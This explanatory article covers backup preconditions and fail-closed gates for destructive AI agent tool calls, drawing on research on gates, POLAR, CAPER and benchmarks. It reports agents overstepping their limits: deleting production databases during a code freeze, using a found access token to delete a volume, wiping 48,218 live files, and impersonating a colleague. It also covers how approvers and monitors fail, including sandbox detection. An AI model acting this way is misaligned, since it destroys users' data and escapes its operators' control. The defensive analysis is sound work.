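# When the backup fails before a destructive action: refusing or proceeding in autonomous tool use

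## What a backup precondition is and what it means to fail closed

A backup precondition is a rule that a destructive action, such as deleting a database table or overwriting a file, may run only after there is a usable backup of whatever it affects. The rule is old in system administration, but it matters more now that AI agents do some of this work. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools, often with no person checking each step. It can delete a table as easily as it can read one. The backup can also fail, so someone has to decide in advance whether the deletion should still go ahead if it does.

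### The orders table

In an invented example, an online shop runs a 40 GB database with a table of orders from a sales system it has retired. A developer tells an agent to drop that table, which means deleting it and all its rows. The shop requires a dump first, a file from which an administrator could rebuild the database. The agent starts the dump, but the backup disk fills up and the dump stops with an error, leaving an incomplete file. The orders table is still intact, and the next step in the agent's plan is to drop it.

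An agent's model only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, which requests one operation, such as dropping the table. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, receives the request and runs it. A programmer can add a gate before the call runs, which is code that checks the precondition and then allows or denies the call. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) defines a gate as a function that takes the tool's name, the call's arguments and the current state of the database, and returns either "allow" or "reject". The paper's gates call no language model and write nothing. When a gate rejects a call, the tool never runs, and the agent receives a reason instead of a result and can plan again.

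Dropping the orders table is a destructive action because it removes state without preserving it. Renaming the table is not destructive, since every row remains. An action is reversible if someone can restore the prior state by known means, in time and without unacceptable expense or effort. The backup precondition is meant to make a destructive action reversible before it runs. A backup is any copy from which an administrator can restore the prior state, and a snapshot is a backup of the state at one moment.

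The agent has to make the copy before it makes the change. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must edit a file after its backup service has failed. It can copy the file before or after editing it. Either way there is a backup file on the disk, but only copying first preserves the original. A log entry showing that the agent called the backup tool, as it did in the orders case, is therefore weak evidence that the original was saved.

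The shop could also do without a gate and write the rule into the agent's instructions. Ma and colleagues tested roughly that arrangement on seven models, with tasks that required a protective step, such as copying the original file, scanning content or checking access. When the researchers made the protective step fail, agents went on unprotected in 41 of 249 runs. In the file tasks, which are the closest match to a backup, they did so in 8 of 84 runs. The instructions-only approach looks worse in the runs where nothing was broken, because agents still acted without the required protection in 84 of 251. The models included some old and small ones, such as GPT-4o mini, and one model, DeepSeek Flash, kept its protection in all 36 runs with targeted failures, so the rates are a poor guide to the strongest current systems. They do suggest that when a rule exists only in the instructions, its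 reliability depends on the model.

### Failing closed and failing open

A system fails closed if it denies the action when the gate or the backup fails or gives no clear result, and fails open if it lets the action run anyway. The full disk is the easy case, because the dump program reports an error. The dump could also hang and report nothing, the gate could time out while reading the backup disk, or a bug could crash the gate before it allows or denies the action. In all of these cases, the shop keeps its orders table if the system fails closed and loses it if the system fails open.

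Under STIG Viewer's *V-68459* (2019), an American defence guideline, code fails closed when a failure follows the same execution path as a refusal. For example, a function that checks whether a user has authority should return "false" both when the user lacks it and when an error occurs inside the function. The code then has only two outcomes to handle, with no separate error case for a programmer to forget.

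Some agent systems fail closed and others fail open. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a tool-call gateway that fails closed. One of its layers uses a language model to check each call, and if that model has not loaded or has run out of memory, the gateway denies every tool call on the system until the model recovers. Reddy and colleagues did not want bugs in their gates to block legitimate work, so if a gate raises an exception, their harness records the error and lets the original call through.

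That worry was reasonable, since one of their four gates had a precision of 5%, meaning that only about one in twenty of its refusals was correct. But their agents worked in a simulated airline, where a wrongly allowed booking change loses a point on a benchmark and the next run starts from a fresh database, whereas the shop has only one orders table. The same design choice can be right in the simulator and wrong in the shop because the consequences of a mistake are different.

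### Which harm the system should avoid

What counts as safe when a door loses power depends on the harm people fear. An emergency exit with a magnetic lock has to unlock so that people aren't trapped inside, while a bank vault has to stay locked to prevent theft. Many doors can guard against both harms. As iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022) explain, the electric lock on most access-controlled doors only limits entry, so in a power cut the outside can stay locked while anyone inside can still leave.

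A gate can likewise deny the drop while still letting the agent read tables, measure free disk space or retry the dump. This seems better than the blanket denial in *Governed MCP*, which also blocks calls that might fix the problem. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots that take commands from language models, makes a similar distinction. An invalid signature, stale data or a crash in the checking code stops any ordinary action. A separate policy authorises a small set of emergency actions in advance, such as halting all movement or releasing a dangerous grip, because failing to stop a robot is worse than preventing it from working.

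In the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, a system that *fails safe* prevents damage to specified data, property and life, although security may suffer. One that *fails secure* stays in a secure state, although something may be harmed. By these definitions, a gate that refuses to drop the orders table fails safe because it protects data from damage, even though "fail closed" sounds like a term for locks.

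General standards let organisations choose which way their systems fail. Open Security Architecture's *SC-24 Fail in Known State* has blanks where each organisation writes in the state its systems should fail into. For a backup precondition, the relevant harm is the permanent loss of data, or of a service that depends on the data. Refusing has drawbacks that someone has to weigh case by case, but refusing to drop the orders table leaves it unchanged.

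### The argument from 1975

The classic case for refusing by default concerns access to files. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting stored information. One of them, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is the principle of fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Nobody has access by default, and the system identifies the conditions under which it grants access. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reproduces the original page for a course on computer security.

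Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a large system always contains some objects that its designers did not consider properly. These objects are protected if the rules list what is allowed, but exposed if the rules list only what is forbidden.

The other reason concerns mistakes in the mechanism itself. When a mechanism grants permission explicitly, a mistake tends to produce a refusal. Someone who should have had access complains, and an administrator soon finds the fault. When a mechanism works from a list of exclusions, a mistake tends to let people in. Saltzer and Schroeder write that this failure "may go unnoticed in normal use", and people rarely report access that they should not have had. They argue for simple designs for a related reason, which is that normal use does not usually include attempts to use improper access paths and so does not reveal that such paths exist.

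In the exclusion form of the shop's rule, the gate blocks the drop if it receives a report that the dump failed. A hung dump produces no such report, so the drop goes ahead. In the permission form, the gate allows the drop only if it has positive evidence of a usable dump. A hung process, a crashed check and a partial file on a full disk all fail to provide that evidence, so the gate blocks the drop in each case without a special rule.

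The principle's name can mislead because safety engineers use "fail-safe" differently, to describe equipment whose breakdown leads to a harmless state. When the cable of an old railway semaphore signal snaps, the arm returns to "danger" and trains stop. When a train's air brakes lose pressure, the brakes come on. Engineers start from a hazard and work out which state is harmless, which may be open, shut, moving or still. Saltzer and Schroeder start from a request for access and treat refusal as the harmless answer. Smith (2012), who reviewed how the eight principles fared, treats the popular slogan "deny by default" as a narrower variant for access control and thinks the original wording also suits safety and control systems. His example is a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out but still opens for people inside during an emergency.

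Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, argues that the 1975 reasoning depends on an unstated assumption that the goal of a computer system is to use information. Under that assumption, refusing Alice a new file does her no harm, because she still has everything she had before. Refusal can cause harm when software controls physical objects. Massacci's starkest example is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which the pilots tried to override the anti-stall software, but the software, acting on faulty sensor data, kept control and put the aircraft into a dive. He also observes that nearly all the examples in that part of the 1975 paper are about reading information. Applying the principle to deletion therefore extends it.

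The extension works for the orders table. After a refusal the shop is in Alice's position, with the same table and the same options as before. Massacci's objection would apply fully if dropping the table were itself a remedy, for instance if a live database were about to run out of space and deleting the old orders were the quickest way to save it. Leaving everything as it is would then not keep the database stable.

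### Why a gate that fails open looks healthy

The argument about noticing mistakes applies to both reading and deleting, and it is probably stronger for backups than for file access. Suppose a bug in the shop's gate makes it accept any reply from the dump program as success. The agent drops the orders table and correctly reports that the job is done. The same thing happens with the next fifty deletions, and the logs contain no denied calls. The bug is discovered months later, when a customer disputes an old order and an administrator opens a dump file that ends halfway through.

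If the gate has the opposite bug and rejects good dumps, it stops the first deletion, and the developer finds out the next morning. A missing backup can go unnoticed for longer, because only a restore exposes it and shops restore data far less often than they delete it.

Experiments with agents are consistent with this. Counting both targeted and random failures, Ma and colleagues found 50 runs in which an agent lost its protection after something broke, and in 39 of them the agent still completed the task. A team that measured only task completion would have counted those 39 as successes. In their airline, Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of the failures with GPT-4o mini as the agent left the database in a wrong state without any tool error, so an operator reading the transcript would have seen nothing wrong.

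Saltzer and Schroeder's reasoning depends on a refusal reaching someone who cares about it. In 1975 that was the user at the terminal. With an unattended agent, the refusal goes first to the agent, which may look for another way to finish the job. The benefit of early detection therefore depends on the harness also telling a person.

### Permission and judgement

A good dump shows that the shop could get the table back, not that the agent has permission to delete it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reviews reported incidents, including one in which a Replit coding agent deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. That deletion would have been unauthorised even with a perfect backup. Permission doesn't remove the need for a backup either. The developer had every right to ask for the drop, but asked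 on the understanding that a dump would exist by the time it ran.

Judgement is about whether this particular deletion is wanted. Suppose the shop's accountants still run a yearly report on the old orders, and the developer has forgotten this. Dropping the table is then a mistake, even though the agent has permission and the dump is complete. Someone can restore the table from the dump, but the report will fail until they do.

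The gates that Reddy and colleagues studied only work for rules that code can check from the call and the current state of the system. Code can check many permissions and whether a usable dump exists, but not whether the developer would still want the table deleted after talking to the accountants. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary uses the term "prescript" for a rule that people must follow before they get access to something, and they value such rules for giving people a chance to use their judgement. A backup precondition has the same form but lacks that benefit, because a script can take the dump and satisfy the gate without anyone having thought about the deletion.

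## Deciding which actions need a backup first

An agent working on the shop's database might make a hundred tool calls in an afternoon, and most of them, such as counting the rows in the orders table, need no backup. The gate has to classify every call to find the ones that do, such as dropping the table, before it can apply the precondition. This is hard when a call only names the script or server that does the harm.

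### Four kinds of action

A gate can sort calls by what it would take to get the earlier state back.

| Kind of action | Example | Way back | What the gate should ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Counting the rows in a table | None needed | Nothing |
| Reversible by a local backup | Dropping a table, overwriting a file | Restore the backup | A usable backup of everything the action changes |
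| Reversible only by a compensating action | Placing an order, starting a rented server | Cancel the order, terminate the server | A compensating action that still works, at a cost someone has accepted |
| Irreversible | Sending an email, disclosing a password | None | A person's decision, since no backup helps |

A compensating action makes up for an earlier action without fully undoing it. If the agent rents a server by mistake, terminating the server stops the charges, but the shop still pays for the hours it ran. A compensating action can also be destructive. Terminating a server may erase its disk, so if the agent has stored anything there, the agent needs to back it up first.

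Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use a similar scheme for a different problem, which is what an agent can do when the user changes the instructions halfway through a task. They sort actions into four classes:

- *Idempotent* actions, such as reading a file, leave the outside world unchanged.
- *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse. Deleting a newly created file undoes its creation.
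- *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse, but a follow-up can leave things in an acceptable state. Someone who has booked a ticket can cancel it and pay a fee.
- *Irreversible* actions have no compensation, or only one that costs too much. A settled payment is an example.

The scheme comes from the saga pattern in database research, which pairs each step of a long job with a step that compensates for it. Zhai and colleagues argue that even a smarter agent can't remove the downsides of actions in the last two classes. For example, better planning doesn't let an agent unsend an email.

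The name of the first class, "idempotent", could mislead someone writing a gate. Programmers call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once, and the paper's formal definition includes this condition. Deleting a file also meets this condition, because a second deletion changes nothing further. The gate should therefore check the definition's other condition, that the action changes nothing outside the agent.

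Zhai and colleagues list deleting unique data without a backup as an irreversible action. The same deletion is reversible if a backup exists when it runs, so a gate can't rely on a fixed "reversible" label for the drop command.

They also class a sent email as compensable, because the sender can send a correction, whereas the table above calls it irreversible. The right class depends on the email's content, since a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but can't undo the disclosure of a customer's password. A gate that can't distinguish between these emails should treat both as irreversible.

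### A score and a way back

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace the single label with a score and a proposed recovery sequence. Someone who knows the domain first writes down how each tool that changes something relates to the other tools. There are five possible relations, and each gives a score between 0 and 1:

- Another tool exactly undoes the action. The score is *w*, the writer's confidence in the entry.
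- The action is reversible if some condition holds in the current state. The score is *w* if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.
- Another tool compensates for the action at a loss, such as a cancellation fee. The score is *w* × (1 − loss).
- The action uses something up for good. The score is 0.
- The action has an effect outside the system. The score is 0.

If the writer's confidence is 0.95 and the loss is 0.1, for example, a compensable action scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.

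Before a call runs, POLAR works backwards through these relations to find steps that would undo the call, and checks any conditions against the current state of the database. The sequence's score is the lowest score among its steps. In the version that Kang and colleagues tested, the gate denies the call if it finds no complete sequence or the score is below 0.80.

A backup precondition would fit the second relation well. Restoring the dump undoes the drop only if a usable dump exists now. The shop's dump is half-written and therefore unusable, so the drop scores 0.

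Zhai and colleagues label each tool before the task begins and use the labels to recover after a change of plan, while POLAR assesses each call afresh and produces a sequence that an administrator can read. Zhai and colleagues also accept a follow-up message as compensation for an outside effect, whereas POLAR gives a score of 0 to any action marked as having one. POLAR's stricter treatment of outside effects seems safer for a gate meant to prevent permanent loss.

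Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery sequence is only a hypothesis. POLAR doesn't carry out the steps or simulate the state after the action. Its verdict also depends on the hand-written entries. If the writer lists a way to undo a tool's effects but forgets to record that the tool also has a permanent effect, the gate can approve a call that it should deny.

Tests of POLAR gave mixed results. Kang and colleagues ran six models, most of them small, on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on the airline tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the retail tasks, one larger model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. For that model, POLAR most often blocked the call to return delivered goods, stopping it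 150 times because of its outside effect, even though customers are usually entitled to return things.

Another test raises doubts about the gains on the airline tasks. The researchers removed every recovery method except exact inverses, which the airline's entries didn't contain, so the gate blocked nearly every change. One small model gained 0.087 points under this restriction and 0.080 with the full scheme, so the experiment gives no evidence that sorting actions by their relations worked better than refusing nearly every change. The task score also doesn't measure prevented harm. POLAR is therefore more convincing as a way to record which actions are reversible than as a tested safeguard.

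### The same command in two workspaces

Both schemes assume that the gate can identify what a call does. That is reasonable for a tool called "cancel reservation", but much less so for a shell command, which can start any program on the machine.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a user who asks an agent to remove the files produced by earlier builds and recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. The tool `make` builds software from recipes in a file called a Makefile, and by convention `make clean` deletes the files from earlier builds. In one workspace, the recipe deletes only the folder of build files, but in another it deletes the source code and the folder that holds the project's history. An approver that sees only the request and the command, which are identical in both cases, can't tell them apart.

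Reading the Makefile would settle this case. But a recipe can call a script, which can call another script or a compiled program whose source code is missing. Wu and colleagues therefore built CAPER, which runs the command first and decides afterwards whether to keep the result:

1. The agent proposes a command. CAPER takes a snapshot of the agent's container, an isolated environment that holds its files and has no network access.
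2. CAPER runs the command in the container while a tracing program records which files it touches, which processes it starts and which connections it attempts. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
3. CAPER compares the files before and after the run and writes an effects report of at most 8 KB. The report covers lasting file changes, attempted connections, visible output and any reading of credentials. For small text files, it includes the changed text.
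4. A separate language model, the approver, reads the user's request, the conversation so far, the command and the report, and then allows or blocks the command.
5. If the approver allows the command, the container keeps its new state and the agent receives the output, so the command runs only once. If the approver blocks it, CAPER discards the container, starts a fresh one from the snapshot and tells the agent why.

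One of their test cases resembles the orders table example. A user asks for a database migration with `make migrate`, but the recipe also drops three tables. The effects report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver blocked the command, citing data loss without a backup. The agent then copied the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact. Anthropic's Claude Code Auto Mode, which judges commands mainly from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, had allowed the original command.

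### How well observing effects works

Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on SABER, a benchmark of ordinary programming requests that lead to a specific harm if the agent is careless, such as leaked credentials or deleted data. They used the 682 tasks that need only a shell, and calculated harm rates from the tasks that had a verdict for every system. With CAPER, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six other systems and 19.7% with no approval. The researchers had corrected the benchmark's automatic judging, which might have favoured their own system, but CAPER also had the lowest rate under the original judging, at 9.0%.

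CAPER's results are less impressive for the harms that a backup addresses. In SABER's data-destruction tasks, the rate was 14.3% with CAPER and 13.0% with Auto Mode. In its file-system destruction tasks, the rate was 10.6% with CAPER and 8.5% with CARE, a checker that relies mostly on fixed rules. Each gap is probably a single task, so the systems are nearly tied. Much of CAPER's overall lead comes from other harms, especially leaked information, where its rate was 4.3% and the six other systems all had rates of at least 18.5%.

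The second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, is closer to the `make clean` problem. Wu and colleagues adapted it from tasks written for YoloFS, a file system that stages an agent's changes for a person to review later. In each of the 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks for something harmless, such as building a project with a particular tool, but the tool also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these tasks with CAPER, 71.6% with no approval and between 35.3% and 94.1% with the six other systems.

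A low rate of harm is weak evidence that an approver can recognise harm, since one that blocks every command also prevents harm. Each dangerous task therefore has a safe version with the same request, command and files, except that the tool's code is harmless. An approver that blocks a command because it looks suspicious will also block the safe version, so comparing results on the two versions shows whether an approver recognises harm or is merely strict.

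CAPER blocked one of the 102 twins (1.0%). Without the effects report, the same approver blocked 61.8%. In another version, a model predicted the effects from the command and the files it referred to. Harm fell to 3.9%, lower than with CAPER, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. A cautious prediction can prevent as much harm as an observation, so the main benefit of observing the effects is that the approver blocks far less legitimate work.

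Few of the twins involve deleting anything, so they can't show how CAPER treats deletions the user wants. On SABER, caution seems to have kept agents from completing some tasks, since they safely completed 48.6% of tasks with CAPER and 57.4% with no approval.

Who reads the evidence also matters. YoloFS shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets it revert them. Agents reverted something in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and only 3 of those ended in harm. They reverted nothing in the other 36 runs, and 33 of those ended in harm. The summary was available every time, but YoloFS relied on the agent that had proposed the command to notice the problem.

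CAPER adds about half a second to an allowed command and a second and a half to a blocked one, and the approver takes about three seconds to decide. The whole task costs about 1.9 cents in model fees, compared with 0.6 cents for the agent alone.

CAPER's limits are more serious for the shop. It covers only shell commands, and its rollback restores only the files in the container. The orders table is on a database server that a command in the container can't reach while the network is off, so the effects report would show an attempted connection but not a missing table. To observe the drop safely, the shop would have to run it on a copy of the 40 GB database.

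A program could also detect the sandbox or delay its damage, and Wu and colleagues didn't test CAPER against an attacker who tries this. Safety also depends heavily on the approver. When they used a weaker model as the approver, 33.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm even with the effects report.

### Forty-eight thousand files

A case from September 2026 shows how a command can affect files it doesn't name. According to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post is no longer online, and all the press accounts rely on it, so the details are one person's version of events.

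The developer had asked for 11 repairs to software that analyses stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, the instructions were to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The first ten repairs went smoothly. The last was to replace an old test copy of the project, and the agent wrote a Python script to delete that copy.

The test copy contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location, in this case the live files. The script was supposed to avoid symbolic links, but a junction is a different kind of link, as Volný's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains. The script therefore followed the junctions and deleted live files.

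None of the accounts mentions a backup taken just before the script ran. The developer had a local Git repository, which stores earlier versions of a project's files, but the script deleted its stored contents and history too. The surviving index listed 7,221 file paths, but none of the files could be restored from it. Claude Code's built-in undo wouldn't have helped either. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* reports that the undo feature tracks edits made with the agent's own file tools, but not deletions made by shell commands.

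A backup precondition could have failed here without any error. The script appeared to target an old test folder, which the agent had good reason to delete. If a gate had required a backup of that folder, a typical backup tool might have copied the 7,332 disposable files and recorded the junctions as links. The gate would then have allowed the script to run with none of the 48,218 live files saved. The gate has to account for everything the action can reach, which may be far more than the folder in the command.

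Sometimes the text of a command is enough to show that it is destructive. Willison (2025) quotes a command that deleted most of a user's Mac: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The last item, `~/`, is the user's whole home directory, and a simple rule could have blocked the command before it ran.

That rule would probably have missed the accident described in Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. The agent was testing a check that stops a clean-up script from deleting important folders. The check correctly flagged the home directory as dangerous, but the test's own clean-up step reused the variable that held the directory's path and deleted the directory. Someone who read only that step might have seen a harmless-looking variable name. The developer had no daily backup but recovered most of the data from other records.

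### Actions that nobody has classified

The gate needs a rule for new tools and unfamiliar scripts. The safest rule is to treat an unclassified action as destructive until someone shows otherwise, which is consistent with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

How practical this rule is depends mostly on how much time and storage a backup takes. In CAPER's container, a snapshot takes about a third of a second and usually adds less than a kilobyte of data, so the agent can easily take one before every command. But an agent that had to dump the shop's whole database before every unfamiliar query would be almost useless.

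The downside is even greater when no backup can cover the action, because the gate then has to deny it, as with POLAR's blocked returns. If the gate instead passes each doubtful call to a person, that person may stop reading the requests. Wu and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission prompts.

The shop can make fewer backups without relaxing the rule by limiting the agent's access. If the agent's database account can only read, an unfamiliar query can't drop the orders table. The gate can then treat such queries as read-only because the database enforces the limit. The developer can switch to a more powerful account for the few jobs that need one, and only those jobs need a backup.

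Even read-only access can be risky. Reading a password changes nothing in the database, but the agent may repeat it later in a message or a log. CAPER's effects report therefore records when a command reads a credentials file, even if it changes no files. A backup gate can allow the read without requiring a backup, but a separate control has to govern whether the agent can see the password.

### When the backup works and protects nothing

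An outside effect is a change in a system that the backup doesn't cover, such as a customer's inbox or a supplier's order book. Even a good backup of the agent's own files must not count as meeting the precondition for an action with an outside effect.

Suppose the developer asks the agent to email every customer in the old orders table before dropping it, and the agent attaches the wrong file, which contains other customers' addresses. The gate requires a backup, and the backup tool copies the database and the agent's workspace without an error, so the gate allows the emails. An administrator can restore every row and file, but the customers still have one another's addresses. This is worse than a failed dump because the logs show a successful backup and nobody had a reason to stop.

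*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then waited for a reply until the run ended. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would undo neither the new account name nor the message. The paper adds that agent frameworks often keep no record of which outside effects have already happened, so a restored agent can repeat them and may make the same payment twice.

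A gate can avoid this mistake by checking which systems an action affects before accepting a backup. A backup of the shop's database counts only for changes to that database. Many commands have mixed effects. For example, a script might delete a folder and then charge a customer's card. POLAR's weakest-step rule suits these cases because an outside effect like the charge brings the score to 0 even if the folder has a perfect backup.

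When an action has an outside effect that someone can compensate for, the gate can check that the compensating action is still available. For example, an order may be impossible to cancel once the supplier ships it, so the gate has to check the order's current status. If nothing can compensate for the effect, the gate has to deny the action or hold it until a person releases it.

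## Establishing that the backup would restore

Once the gate has classified the drop as destructive, the shop needs evidence that it could restore the orders table. Most backup scripts provide only an exit status, the number a program returns when it stops. Zero means the program encountered no error, but a program can return zero even after writing an empty file or copying the wrong database.

### Verified, failed and unknown

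A backup has three possible outcomes. It is verified if a check has given evidence that it would restore everything the action changes. It has failed if there is evidence that it wouldn't, such as an error message or a missing file. In every other case the outcome is unknown, including when a dump finished without an error but nobody has examined it since.

Many systems record only success or failure, and count an unknown outcome as a success because no error arrived. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) shows how this can go wrong. An engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, was trying to repair a standby server that held a second copy of the site's database. The repair required an empty data folder on the standby, but the engineer emptied the folder on the main server by mistake. The engineer stopped the command within a second or two of noticing, but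 it had already removed about 300 GB. The team couldn't recover the data from the standby because they had wiped it earlier in the same repair.

The team then looked for the daily backups and found none. The backup script used pg_dump, a program that writes a PostgreSQL database to a file. The script ran version 9.2 of pg_dump against a version 9.6 database, and the mismatch made pg_dump stop with an error. The system emailed a warning after each failure, but the receiving mail server rejected the emails because they lacked the right authentication. Nobody was responsible for testing the backups, so the failures went unnoticed.

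GitLab recovered from a snapshot that an engineer happened to have taken about six hours earlier for a test environment. The next best copy was almost 24 hours old. The site was down for about 18 hours and permanently lost the database changes made since the snapshot, which GitLab estimates included 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code survived because GitLab stored it separately.

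If an unknown outcome counts as a success, the precondition is met whenever no failure has been reported. Suppose that 20 of the shop's next 1,000 dumps are unusable and that only 5 of those 20 produce an error. The precondition then blocks 5 deletions and allows 15 that have no usable backup.

A backup that the shop can't check is probably more likely than average to be bad. The full disk, overloaded server or broken connection that ruins a dump can also prevent the check or the warning email.

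Under the strict rule, if nobody examined the dumps, the gate would block the 980 good ones along with the 20 bad ones, and the developers would soon switch it off. This is a reason to examine the dumps, since a check that takes seconds or minutes can settle most unknown outcomes.

### Four properties to check

In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November to 2027. The finished edit had disappeared from a server at Mastiff, the production company. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server and the agent had deleted the edit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

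TV4 disputes this. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, a spokesman first described a technical fault, and the programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no AI agent had acted on its own. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 investigated, blamed human error and found no AI involvement.

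The editors lost their edits, but the raw footage survived, so they could start again. Nobody disputes that the backup failed, but outsiders can't tell why, because TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, according to Tom's Hardware. The backup might have left out the edited files, never reached the disk, been deleted by the same mistake, or existed in a form that wouldn't restore. A usable backup has to avoid all four problems.

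| Property | Cheap check | Thorough check |
|---|---|---|
| It covers everything the action touches | Compare the server, database and tables in the backup with those the tool call affects | Run the action on a restored copy and list what changed |
| It is durably written | Find the file at its destination and compare its size with the last good backup | Read the whole file back and compare checksums |
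| It survives the action itself | Compare where the backup is stored, and who can delete it, with what the action deletes | Delete a disposable test disk in the same way and see whether its backup remains |
| It restores | Read the backup's list of contents and compare software versions | Restore it to a separate place and compare the result with the original |

A checksum is a short value computed from a file's contents. If two files have the same checksum, they are almost certainly identical.

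A gate checks the backup before the deletion, while the original data is still there for comparison. This gives the shop an advantage over GitLab's engineers, who discovered the state of their backups after the data was gone.

### Covering everything the action touches

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, a developer let an agent running Claude Opus 5 work directly on the live database of a personal website. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structure, and ran `prisma migrate diff` to compare two versions of the structure. For this comparison, Prisma can use a temporary "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds from the project's migration files, which record earlier changes to the structure. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the shadow database, and Prisma emptied it.

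The reset affected all 22 tables. The site lost its users and reviews, nearly 130 records about software tools and 21 comparison set-ups. The migration files were also out of date, so two tables, for blog posts and API keys, were missing after the rebuild. Backups saved only part of the data, and the developer had to rebuild the site and refill the database partly from other sources. The AI Incident Database records that most of the content was eventually recovered or rebuilt. Neither account identifies what the backups lacked, so they could have been too old or could have covered only some of the data.

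The episode shows why backup coverage is hard to check. The command's name suggests a harmless comparison, and the agent treated the target as disposable. A gate that relied on this description would have required no backup, or accepted a backup of the wrong database. A simple check in this case is to compare the address the command will empty with the address of every database that matters.

In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, published on Prisma's own blog, Madden (2026) argues that such disasters are failures of tools more than of agents. The argument is persuasive here because if the tool had refused to empty a shadow database that contained users and reviews, the agent's mistake would have produced an error message instead of data loss.

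A backup can also cover the right table and still miss something the command deletes. Suppose the accountants' yearly report from the shop's database is a view, a stored query that reads the orders table. PostgreSQL won't drop a table that a view depends on unless the command includes `CASCADE`, which drops the view as well. A dump of the orders table alone contains every order but not the view. A thorough check would restore the dump to a spare server, run the drop there and compare the lists of tables and views before and after, much as CAPER compares files around a shell command.

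Copies made for another purpose need particular care because people may have deliberately removed data from them. GitLab used its snapshot to load a test environment, where staff routinely removed webhooks (automatic messages to other services) so that the test site wouldn't send them. The restored database therefore had none, and GitLab had to recover them from the original snapshot in a separate step.

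### Writing the backup durably

A backup is durably written if all of it has reached storage that would survive a crash or a power cut. GitLab's daily backups failed this test. According to GitLab's postmortem, the online storage folder was empty, while its first notice about the outage mentions files of only a few bytes. Either way, listing the files and their sizes would have revealed the problem in seconds.

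Less obvious failures come from the way computers write files. An operating system usually holds new data in memory before sending it to the disk, but lets the program continue as if the write were finished. If the power fails in between, the data is lost. A well-written backup program therefore flushes the data to the disk and reports success only after the system confirms the flush. When the backup goes to another machine, the transfer can also stop partway.

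Comparing the new file's size with that of an earlier backup catches many of these failures, as long as the earlier backup was good. If the shop's dumps have been ending early for a month, today's will look normal beside yesterday's. The baseline should be a backup that someone has successfully restored, and the shop should update the expected size as the database grows.

A checksum is a stricter check. The backup program computes one as it produces the data, and the harness computes another by reading the stored file back. If the two match, the storage holds what the program produced. But they would also match if pg_dump produced only half a dump and the storage system stored that half intact, so a checksum can't establish that the backup is complete.

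### Surviving the action itself

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

1. An agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it met a mismatch in some login credentials.
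2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the company's hosting provider, Railway.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also delete volumes.
4. The agent sent one delete request. Railway's system asked for no confirmation, and within nine seconds the live database was gone.
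5. Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so they went too.

The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. PocketOS restored from it, and he spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered it, as Tom's Hardware reported.

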